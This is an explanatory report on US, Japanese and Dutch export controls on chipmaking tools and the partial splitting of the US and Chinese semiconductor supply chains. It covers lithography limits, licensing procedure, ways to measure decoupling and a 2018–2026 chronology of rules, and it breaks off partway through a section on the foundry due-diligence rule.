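# Export controls on chipmaking tools and the splitting of the US and Chinese chip supply chains

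## How chips are made and how exports of the tools are controlled

Export controls on chipmaking tools are government limits on who may buy the machines that make semiconductors, and the parts, software and services that keep those machines running. The United States has tightened its controls against China since 2018, and has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other leading toolmakers, to bring their rules closer to its own. China has responded by restricting materials such as gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, while continuing its long-standing effort to build a chip industry that does not depend on other countries. The US and Chinese supply chains are only partly separated. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists mature-node technology, materials and some tools among the things Chinese firms could still obtain from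 abroad.

Export controls can limit access to chipmaking tools because a few firms in three countries make most of the world's supply, and because one of the tools has no substitute. Both facts follow from how chips are made.

### From wafer to chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. A factory called a fab builds up patterned layers on the wafer, as many as 100 in a modern chip, and each must line up with those beneath it to within nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre. The process involves hundreds of steps and can take four months from design to mass production, according to *How microchips are made*, a guide from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography.

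*6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle that each layer goes through. Deposition lays a thin film on the wafer. A coating machine then covers the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. In lithography, a machine shines ultraviolet light through a reticle, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and uses optics to shrink the image onto the resist. Light makes the most common kind of resist soluble, so a developing fluid can wash away the exposed parts. Etching uses gases or chemical baths to cut the pattern into the film beneath. The fab may also fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts, which creates transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Cleaning removes leftover resist and residue. Inspection tools look for defects and measure whether the pattern is in the right place, since a speck of dust can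 ruin a chip that still has weeks of processing ahead of it.

When the last layer is done, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies. One wafer may hold thousands of small dies or a few dozen large ones. Packaging means mounting each die on a base that carries signals in and out, and covering it with a metal lid that spreads heat.

At this stage, manufacturers also place high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, beside AI processors. The processors cannot run at full speed unless data reaches them fast enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules and decides on licences, put certain kinds of this memory under US control in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS's reason was that advanced AI models need the memory's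 capacity and bandwidth.

| Step | Main toolmakers |
|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Coating and developing resist | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Cleaning | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
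| Inspection and measurement | KLA and Applied Materials (US) |
| Packaging | Applied Materials (US), among many others |

Buyers spent $136.2 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. ASML came first with $27.5 billion, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that these five hold 80–85% of the market and that ASML alone has about 83% of lithography. Nikon and Canon still sell many lithography tools for older kinds of chips. A single chip passes through more than a hundred different tools, so a country that can build good etching machines but not good lithography machines still depends on foreign suppliers to produce finished chips.

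The company whose name is on a chip often doesn't buy the tools used to make it. Nvidia and Huawei design chips and leave the manufacturing to foundries, firms whose fabs make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, are both foundries. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. Controls on tools therefore affect Huawei through the fabs that make its chips.

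The rules sort chip production by node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Chips made at nodes with smaller numbers fit more transistors in the same space and use less power for the same work. For logic chips, which perform computations, US controls classify nodes at or below 16/14 nm as advanced and larger ones as mature. Memory chips have separate thresholds. The House Select Committee on the CCP stresses that mature chips are not obsolete. They are used in cars, factory equipment and weapons, where low cost and durability can matter more than density.

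### Why lithography sets the limit

Every other step works on a pattern that lithography has already printed, so the fineness of that pattern limits how small the transistors can be. An equation known as the Rayleigh criterion gives the limit:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The remaining term, k1, covers all other factors in the process, such as the resist and the design of the reticle. Engineers can lower k1, but according to ASML, it can't physically go below 0.25.

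Immersion DUV, the finest kind of lithography still on sale to China, uses deep ultraviolet light that passes through a layer of water. Its wavelength is 193 nm and its numerical aperture is 1.35. Dividing the first by the second gives 143 nm, and multiplying by 0.25, the lowest possible k1, gives a minimum feature size of about 36 nm. In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, so the same light could do no better than 48 nm. ASML's *Light & lasers* gives 38 nm as the feature size that 193 nm light has made possible, which works out to a k1 of roughly 0.27, so this light and these lenses can print features only slightly smaller than that.

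EUV, or extreme ultraviolet lithography, shortens the wavelength instead. Dividing its 13.5 nm wavelength by a numerical aperture of 0.33 gives 41 nm, which lowers the floor to about 10 nm. For the same k1, EUV prints lines three and a half times finer than immersion DUV, even though its optics gather far less light. ASML's newest EUV machines raise the aperture to 0.55, which lowers the floor to about 6 nm.

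EUV light's shorter wavelength is hard to work with because most materials, including lenses, absorb it, so the machine steers the light with mirrors inside a vacuum. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* describes mirrors with more than 100 coatings, polished so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be one millimetre high. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it has a single supplier for their optics, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT. ASML has warned investors that without Zeiss it would effectively have to stop doing business.

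The equation applies to a single exposure, but a fab can expose the same layer more than once. Suppose one exposure can print lines no closer than 76 nm apart. A fab can split the pattern in two and print the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first, which puts the lines 38 nm apart. Each extra pass requires more deposition and etching and adds another chance of misalignment, so costs rise and a smaller share of the chips work. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese engineers have used this method to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Node names are labels and do not give the size of any one feature, so a 7 nm process does not need 7 nm lines.

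Multiple exposures also make it harder to separate tools for mature chips from tools for advanced ones, a distinction the controls depend on. ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion machine, is suited to making mature 28 nm chips but can also help a fab make 7 nm chips. Licensing officials therefore have to judge how the buyer will use it.

EUV machines are used commercially only to make the most advanced chips. The Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019, and ASML has never delivered one to a Chinese-owned fab. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it. The account came from Bloomberg, which cited people familiar with the talks.

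### Why a tool needs its maker for life

A fab still needs the seller's support after it buys a lithography machine. The pulses of light that print the pattern also warm the optics, and a distortion of a few nanometres can spoil a chip, so thousands of small motors adjust the lenses or mirrors during operation. Parts wear out and software needs updating. ASML says in *Customer support* that it meets more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, partly by storing spares close to its customers' machines. Its recruitment page, also titled *Customer Support*, lists over 10,000 support engineers for more than 5,000 machines, or about two per machine.

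Other toolmakers have service businesses too, and the House Select Committee on the CCP concludes that a fab cannot keep its lines commercially competitive without a continuing relationship with its suppliers. Governments that want to slow a fab can therefore restrict spare parts and engineers' visits as well as sales of new machines. They can also restrict software keys, the codes that unlock a program or machine or renew the right to use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security specified in December 2024 that a key falls under the same controls as whatever it unlocks.

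Unlike sales bans, service controls affect tools already installed. More than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese fabs. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would cut off their maintenance, software updates and spare parts. Critics cited by IO+ say Chinese chipmakers might respond by taking the machines apart, modifying them and copying them. Who is right depends on how long an unserviced machine keeps printing accurately enough for advanced chips, compared with how long it takes to build a working copy. For the finest work, the machine would probably lose that accuracy long before a copy was ready, because the optics need so much correction, but mature-node production can tolerate more drift.

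### What a licence is and who decides

An export control requires the seller to get the government's permission, called a licence, before a sale, but does not necessarily forbid the sale. The US system that covers chipmaking tools deals with dual-use items, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. *Export Controls* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains that the government may block an item's export to an adversary and allow the same item to go to an ally. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which sales of US-controlled items need a licence. Under some rules, BIS's controls also cover tools that firms in other countries make with US technology.

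The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shares decisions on licence applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, each of which may recommend approval or denial. BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on licence applications, sets the timetable. BIS has 9 days to check an application and refer it to the other departments, which then have 30 days to respond with reasons. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days, though BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)* describes this period as an average. A department that loses has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. A department that loses that vote has 5 days to appeal to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, which also has 11 days. If it loses again, it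 has 5 days to appeal to the President.

Those intervals add up to 90 days, the regulation's limit for settling an application or sending it to the President. An exporter may wait much longer, because the limit excludes time when BIS is having a buyer checked abroad, another government is preparing assurances about how the buyer will use the goods, or the applicant has agreed to a delay.

An application can end in three ways.

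An approved licence covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application, and often carries conditions. BIS may revoke it, in whole or in part, without notice. A company planning on several years of licensed deliveries is therefore relying on policy to stay the same throughout.

Before BIS denies a license application, it sends the applicant a letter stating that it intends to do so and, as far as security allows, why. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. For some items and buyers, BIS announces a presumption of denial in advance, which means it will refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve.

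*Returned without action* means that BIS sends the application back without a decision, according to *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the item needs a licence, the exporter still may not ship it, and resubmitting the application starts a new review period. BIS also sends back applications for goods that turn out to need no licence, and the exporter may ship those goods at once.

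It is unclear how well the review works in practice. GAO found that BIS did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information, which is held in several classified and unclassified systems. Officials in those departments also said that BIS had sometimes removed licence conditions after everyone had agreed on them. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while controls on China and Russia grew considerably over the same period.

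### The American reasons and the Chinese objection

The US government's case begins with what advanced chips can do. In its December 2024 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that they could help China to modernise its armed forces, design and test weapons of mass destruction, and run mass surveillance. AI features in the argument as a multiplier: the same rule warns that advanced models could support powerful cyberattacks and make it easier for people without expert training to develop such weapons. The newest statement of these reasons, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds disinformation and the theft of algorithms. (It writes "SI", for Super Intelligence, where earlier rules had "AI", because of an executive order.)

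BIS argues that a ban on selling advanced chips to China would leave a gap if China could still buy the machines to make them. The bureau also points to military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. Under such a policy, a promise that a tool will serve only civilian customers is hard to rely on.

The Chinese government rejects the whole US approach to export controls. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports the foreign ministry's response to the November 2026 rule, which concerned chips and data centres, but its objections apply equally to tools. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, suppressing China's high-technology industries and disrupting global supply chains. Guo also objected to what China calls long-arm jurisdiction,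 the application of US law to dealings between China and third countries.

The American record gives some support to the charge that the controls serve commercial as well as military ends. The Congressional Research Service describes the policy as an effort to keep sensitive technology from China's armed forces, preserve the US lead and slow the growth of Chinese competitors. It also records that in August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Several former US officials complained that this amounted to negotiating over national security for money. The military reasons could still be genuine, because a chip that trains a commercial model can also train a military one. A control strict enough to stop military training will therefore also hold back commercial training.

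## Deciding what would count as a full split

In a full split between the US and Chinese chip supply chains, neither side would buy from the other, or need to, at any layer of advanced chip production. Forecasts are rarely this exact. An analyst interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *The U.S. and China are engaged in a race over chip development* thought the supply chain could "completely split into two parallel ecosystems" and that this was already happening. Scoring that forecast would first require agreement on whether, for example, a single Japanese valve in a Chinese machine would refute it.

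Each side has to include more than one country. EconPol's *Global Semiconductor Value Chain* lists South Korea, Taiwan and China as the key exporters of finished chips, and the United States, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands as net exporters of equipment. A count of direct trade between the United States and China would miss a Dutch lithography machine in a Shanghai fab. The US side therefore means the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. This grouping is a convenience, and the answers would change if one of those governments stopped cooperating with Washington.

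Products are harder to assign to a side than governments are. The US chip industry spends roughly $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, and 95% of that goes to companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Japan. Yet those regions make or assemble only 68% of the goods, according to a Semiconductor Industry Association study described in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). Either the seller's home government or the government where the factory stands could stop a delivery. A purchase should therefore count as trade between the sides if either the seller or the factory is on the other side from the buyer.

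### The eight layers

Chip production starts with design software, which engineers use to lay out a chip's circuits and check them before manufacture. Tools form the next layer, followed by the parts and servicing that keep them accurate. The materials layer includes wafers, photoresist, gases and metals. Wafer fabrication is the service that foundries sell. Memory is a separate layer because an AI processor and its high-bandwidth memory usually come from different manufacturers. Finished chips come next, followed by the software that runs on them, such as Nvidia's CUDA programming platform. Developers who have written code for one company's chips may have to rewrite much of it for another's.

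An average across layers of the supply chain is a poor guide to whether the split is complete, because a gap in one layer can stop production. Wang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* that Chinese-made equipment accounted for roughly 35% of the tools installed at fabs in China in 2025. But a fab that lacks one necessary kind of tool cannot produce chips, whatever the overall share.

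### Trade and dependence

For every layer there are two questions to ask. Does trade still flow? And could each side carry on if it stopped?

In *Power and Interdependence*, Keohane and Nye (2012) explain why the amount of trade cannot show how dependent a country is. They call a country sensitive if an outside change hurts it before it has adjusted its policies, and vulnerable if the change would keep hurting it afterwards. In one of their examples, the United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but whether this made it vulnerable depended on how much time and money it would take to find substitutes.

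China still needs EUV tools but imports none, so a trade count would record this part of the supply chain as already split. China has no substitute that works in production, and its toolmakers held only 0.2% of the world lithography market in 2025, according to Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026) in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*.

Chinese fabs make 7 nm chips on imported immersion DUV machines, so whether China can "carry on" depends on which chips it has to make. A reasonable default is the advanced chips that each side makes or buys today, in similar quantities. By that standard, China depends on immersion DUV, and its lack of EUV counts as a technical lag, not a dependence. A forecast in which China mass-produces 3 nm chips needs a stricter standard, under which the lack of EUV is a dependence.

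Companies on both sides, by contrast, still trade mature chips, although fabs on both sides could make many of the same products. If the trade stopped, prices would rise and some buyers would face delays while they tested new suppliers, but much of the production could move. The definition covers mature chips only where advanced production or its products depend on them. For example, an AI server needs mature chips to regulate its power.

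The answer also depends on how long the interruption lasts. Suppose a fab uses 100 replacement lenses a year and has 150 in stock, and a domestic supplier needs three years to learn to make them. The fab can run for 18 months, then has no replacements for the next 18. It would therefore count as independent over one year but not over two. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) recommends that the United States have mineral reserves and backup suppliers that chipmakers have approved in advance. In the example, a larger stock of lenses would keep the fab running longer, and an approved backup supplier would shorten the time it goes without them.

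Dependence can also be lopsided, and Keohane and Nye regard that imbalance as a source of bargaining power, because the side that would lose less can more credibly threaten to stop trading. So the questions need separate answers for each side. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers comes from China. Five percent of a $27 billion annual bill would be $1.35 billion, which is small for this industry. But a cheap input can be the hardest to replace, and Ruberry also reports that China has some 90% of the rare earths needed to manufacture chips.

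### Decoupling and other terms

In *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, Bateman (2022) notes that "decoupling" can mean anything from a marginal reduction in how much the two countries rely on each other to a total technological divorce. Bateman uses the weak sense, in which decoupling has been under way for years. A reader who assumes the strong sense could easily mistake a statement that decoupling is "well underway" for a much bolder claim.

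ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a "full decoupling" in which US semiconductor firms lose all their revenue from China, but this would not necessarily be a full split. The definition covers only US firms' sales to China. The model also assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, so firms in Europe, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could pick up some of the lost business. China might then buy nothing from American firms and still depend on Dutch and Japanese ones.

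An embargo is a legal ban on trade. A government can impose one overnight, but the other side may need many years to build a substitute for what it blocks. De-risking, by contrast, usually means reducing the most dangerous dependences while other trade continues, so a successful policy might barely show in the trade figures. DW's *Von der Leyen outlines EU's position on China* (2023) reports that in March 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called decoupling from China neither viable nor in Europe's interest and proposed to "de-risk" the relationship instead.

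Self-sufficiency is stricter than a full split because it requires a country to make everything itself. CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling* cites an industry estimate that fully self-sufficient local supply chains would require at least $1 trillion of upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35–65%. After a full split, the United States could still buy lithography machines from the Netherlands. China has no comparable group of advanced suppliers outside the US side, so a full split would come close to requiring it to be self-sufficient.

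None of these terms describes how good the chips are. China might remain several generations behind after a full split, or it might catch up without one, while its fabs still buy Japanese photoresist.

### What the published indices measure

The most developed index of decoupling comes from Han, Jiang and Mei (2022), in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance*, who use patent citations. They begin with how readily Chinese patents cite American ones:

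p(China→US) = (citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

A value of 1 means that Chinese patents cite a US patent as readily as a Chinese one, and 0 means that they never cite US patents. The same calculation in the other direction gives p(US→China). Two measures follow:

Decoupling = 1 − [p(China→US) + p(US→China)] / 2

China's dependence on the US = p(China→US) − p(US→China)

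If the two values are, for example, 0.10 and 0.04, decoupling is 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and China's dependence is 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the study's data, which run from 2000 to 2019, US–China decoupling actually did average 0.93, compared with 0.51 between the United States and the European Union.

Decoupling was high but, contrary to the usual account, fell steadily after 2000, while China's dependence rose until about 2009 and then declined. Semiconductors were among the fields in which China depended most on US technology. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026), a later summary with data to 2021, again finds growing integration. The earlier paper also found that more decoupling in a field predicted more Chinese dependence two years later. It suggests that this happens because firms cut off from foreign technology fall behind and then have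 to import it.

The index is a sound measure of how inventors draw on each other's work, but it cannot show whether the supply chains have split. Han and colleagues caution that it does not directly shed light on supply chains, and their data end before the United States introduced its broad controls on chipmaking tools in October 2022. Also, if neither country cites the other, both values are zero, so the index shows no dependence. That would be wrong for machines such as EUV tools, which China does not buy but still needs.

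Other measures of knowledge flows give different results. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Current State of US-China Technological Decoupling*, says joint research papers suggest ties are as strong as ever, while some patent evidence shows fewer cross-citations. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) applies the same kind of ratio as Han and colleagues to AI patents. VoxChina's summary of the same title reports that Chinese patents rely heavily on US technology, while US reliance on China is more limited. These results may help a forecaster judge how fast China could develop a substitute, but not whether a fab can get a replacement part next month.

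### Three hard cases

A Chinese fab can keep making chips with imported lithography machines after trade stops and the manufacturer no longer services them, but it is using up what is in effect a stockpile of machines. A hypothetical fab that started with 20 machines and stripped two a year for spare parts would have ten left after five years. If Chinese engineers could keep all 20 accurate with Chinese parts, China would no longer depend on foreign servicing. It would still depend on foreign tools until the fab could buy a domestic machine to replace one that was beyond repair.

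A Chinese chip made on a Chinese tool may still rely on Japan if the tool contains Japanese parts. The tool should count as a substitute only if its maker could keep building it without them. Almost every machine contains something foreign, so the test can reasonably ignore any part that could be bought from several sellers who don't belong to the other side. This exempts an ordinary bolt but not a specialised vacuum pump that only one Japanese company makes. The same rule applies to the US side. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, reports that the two South Korean memory makers are replacing some Chinese-made tools and looking for materials and components that rely less on China, in case US controls tighten.

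Samsung and SK Hynix also own fabs inside China, and these are the hardest to classify. They get tools and know-how from the US side and sell memory chips to customers on both sides. Beijing could seize the buildings, but it would lose the owners' engineers and their suppliers' support. Seoul and Washington cannot guarantee the output either, because the fabs are in China. The fabs should therefore be recorded as trade in both directions, not as independent capacity for either side. The test of dependence is whether China could run them without their owners, and whether the owners' customers could get enough memory elsewhere. The companies themselves are also hard to assign to one side. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's potential $45 billion investment in New York was meeting resistance in November 2026.

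### A table to fill in

The table below has 32 cells to be filled in as evidence becomes available. Trade answers are yes or no, with the amount if known. Dependence answers are yes, no or partly, and specify which chips and for how long. Every answer needs a date, since a new rule or machine can change it. A full split requires "no" in all 16 trade cells and "yes" in all 16 dependence cells. Most supply assumptions (a plan's premises about which chips or tools will be available) depend on only one or two rows.

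| Layer | Does China still buy from the US side? | Could China carry on without it? | Does the US side still buy from China? | Could the US side carry on without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | | | | |
| Tools | | | | |
| Parts and servicing | | | | |
| Materials | | | | |
| Wafer fabrication | | | | |
| Memory | | | | |
| Finished chips | | | | |
| Software that runs on the chips | | | | |

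## The restrictions in order, 2018 to 2026

A Chinese company that wants advanced chips can have them made in China, largely on foreign tools, or send its design to a foreign foundry and buy the finished wafers. Washington restricted the two routes at different times, and a buyer shut out of one could often use the other. Almost every restriction left some option legal, and Chinese buyers turned to it, which usually explains what Washington restricted next.

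BIS took some of these steps by publishing rules and others by letter. It can write to a company to say that certain sales now need a licence. The letter takes effect at once and binds only that company. BIS does not have to publish it, so the public tends to learn of it from the company or the press.

### Tools

In 2018 Chinese fabs could buy nearly every kind of chipmaking tool. That October BIS put Fujian Jinhua, a new memory maker, on the Entity List, the first American move against a Chinese fab. US prosecutors accused Jinhua of using trade secrets stolen from the American firm Micron, but a US judge acquitted it in 2024. After the listing, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers and Jinhua's plans stalled, but other Chinese fabs went on buying tools as before.

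The Dutch government had meanwhile licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a customer in China, which press reports identified as SMIC. US officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch government let the licence lapse. It could block the sale without a new rule because EUV machines already required an export licence. Chinese fabs could still buy all of ASML's immersion DUV machines, as well as American tools for the other chipmaking steps.

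BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, but Huawei relied on other companies' fabs, so the listing mattered more for wafers than for tools. BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, with a presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or less and case-by-case review for other items. The word "uniquely" left many tools outside that presumption, since an etching machine that works at 28 nm may also work at 7 nm. By mid-2022 SMIC was making 7 nm chips without EUV. The listing also restricted only sales to SMIC, so the memory makers YMTC and CXMT could still buy most American tools without a licence.

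Some sellers moved work abroad to try to keep supplying listed customers. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how Applied Materials shifted the assembly and testing of some tools to South Korea after BIS listed one of its customers. The company treated these tools as foreign-made. BIS disagreed, and in February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the sales.

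In October 2022 BIS moved from naming buyers to asking what a fab makes. A seller now needed a licence for any US-controlled item if it knew that the item would help a fab in China make chips past one of these thresholds:

- logic chips at 16/14 nm or less
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less (half the distance between repeated features)
- NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more

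YMTC was already selling 128-layer NAND, so the rule affected existing production as well as future plans. Certain tools essential to advanced chips needed a licence no matter which Chinese fab was buying them. BIS also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence to support advanced production in China, even if the tool they were servicing had no American content.

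Japanese and Dutch toolmakers remained largely free to sell. In the preamble to its revision a year later, BIS (2023) answered 43 public comments, many of them about this gap. Commenters argued that foreign toolmakers could undercut the controls, that customers would "design out" American parts, and that no ally had placed similar limits on its own citizens. BIS replied that it had used a "scalpel approach" and that the threat was too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate dual-use controls. The commenters had a point about the gap, because until Japan and the Netherlands acted, ASML could still send its best immersion machines to Chinese fabs that made advanced chips, provided no American worked on the sale.

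Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands began to require them for ASML's newer immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards, in September. Neither government named China. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i remained outside both sets of rules, and a fab can use the NXT:1980i to make 7 nm chips.

BIS brought those two models under US control with its October 2023 revision, most of which took effect on 17 November. A foreign-made machine normally comes under US control only if American content exceeds a set share of its value. For this class of lithography tool, BIS set the share at zero when the buyer was making advanced chips, so one American part was enough. Fabs making mature chips could still buy the same machines. The revision also added other types of tool and extended the licence requirement to all countries under a US arms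 embargo. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over licensing for both models.

The same revision loosened some controls. BIS narrowed the limits on Americans so they could more easily work for companies based in the United States and close allies. It rewrote an entry on tungsten deposition after a commenter pointed out that fabs had used such tools at 90 nm and coarser nodes for more than two decades. A temporary licence gave American and allied toolmakers time to find parts suppliers outside China.

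By late 2024 China was developing domestic suppliers to get around the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described new facilities meant to give Chinese fabs alternative suppliers, and state funding for Chinese toolmakers. Exporters had been asking BIS to say publicly which fabs made advanced chips, because the rule depended on what a fab produced and each seller had to find that out for itself. BIS responded on 2 December 2024 by adding 140 entities to the Entity List, including fabs, toolmakers and investment firms. It also extended US controls to more foreign-made tools, particularly those sold to a designated group of companies on the list, but exempted tools shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and some other allies.

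High-bandwidth memory was the other large gap. Before the package, Samsung and SK Hynix could sell it to Chinese AI chip designers without a US licence. Exporters did not have to comply with the memory controls until 31 December, which left buyers 29 more days to stock up. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a new exception allowed limited exports to less advanced fabs under strict conditions, so that American companies could keep selling for older technologies. China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite (Holland & Knight, 2024).

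### The affiliates rule

The Entity List still applied only to the organisations and addresses that BIS had named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS kept adding names, but registering a new subsidiary takes less time than investigating and listing one. Miller Chevalier's count, which covers all countries, is 82 additions in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October. The September additions included companies that BIS believed had helped SMIC obtain restricted tools.

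On 29 September 2025 BIS issued a rule to avoid having to list affiliates one by one. It extended the restrictions to any company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties, counting their holdings together. For example, if one listed company owned 30% of a fab and another owned 25%, their combined 55% would subject the fab to the restrictions that apply to its owners. If they owned a combined 45%, the rule would not apply automatically, but the seller would have to look more closely at the buyer.

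It is hard to judge how much trade the rule would have stopped. Transport Topics' *US Tightens Export Controls on Chinese Subsidiaries* quotes an unnamed US official who expected no major effect, because the rule targeted companies already under controls. Doug Jacobson, a trade lawyer, expected "more red flags, more delays" while sellers worked out who owned their customers. The two views are compatible, since sellers would have had to check many buyers to stop a smaller number of sales.

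The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Miller Chevalier's mid-2026 review noted that the rule would return automatically in November unless BIS acted. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed four days before the suspension was due to end, prolonged it through 10 January 2027. On the day the American notice appeared, China extended by two months its own suspension of a ban on selling dual-use goods to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

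For now, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can buy items without a licence unless another rule requires one. The October 2022 thresholds still apply to it because they depend on what a fab makes. If BIS does nothing before 10 January, the affiliates rule will come back into force.

Subsystems are the next gap Washington has identified. These are the pumps, valves, power supplies and other modules inside a tool, and a Chinese toolmaker that can buy them abroad does not have to learn to make them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing loopholes in the controls on subsystems. According to Miller Chevalier, BIS planned to carry out the plan's export-control parts by the end of September 2026. BIS's next big rule, in November, mainly concerned chips, data centres and foundries. BIS can also restrict subsystems by letter, so anyone who relies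 on a supply of them has reason to read toolmakers' financial filings as well as the published rules.

### Wafers

Before May 2019, Huawei could have TSMC make any chip it designed, and being added to the Entity List that month did not change this at first. The listing covered American goods and foreign goods with more than 25% American content by value. A wafer made in Taiwan with American machines still fell below that level.

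In May 2020 BIS closed this gap with a new foreign direct product rule. Chips made to Huawei's designs with American technology or tools now needed a licence wherever the foundry was, and every leading foundry used American tools. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and stopped shipping in mid-September, when a grace period ended. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, until BIS widened the rule in August 2020 to cover them.

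The rule covered much more than phone processors. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million for supplying Huawei, without US licences, with sensors and software made in Germany. According to Miller Chevalier, BIS found that Bosch's small compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with the 2020 rule when it appeared.

Other Chinese designers could still use TSMC, and until October 2022 a Shanghai start-up could order an AI chip there meant to rival Nvidia's best. The October 2022 package extended US control to foreign-made chips bound for China that exceeded certain performance levels, whoever had designed them. A year later, BIS adjusted those levels to catch chips that designers had tuned to stay just below the original ones.

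Foundries still had to rely largely on customers to tell them what a chip was for and who would end up with it. In October 2024 it emerged that chips TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, matched the processors inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. The ban on Huawei had not stopped TSMC from making them because they were not ordered in Huawei's name. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes a letter in which John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote that Huawei obtained "millions" of dies this way.

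The US government first responded in November 2024 with a letter ordering TSMC to stop shipping AI chips at 7 nm or less to Chinese customers. These customers could still order phone chips at those nodes, and AI chips at 16 nm if their performance was low enough.

#### The foundry due-diligence rule

In January 2025 BIS replaced this stopgap with a rule for all foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule required a foundry to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nm or less was a restricted AI chip, unless one of three conditions was met. Until then, a foundry had needed a licence if it had reason to think that a chip exceeded the performance levels.

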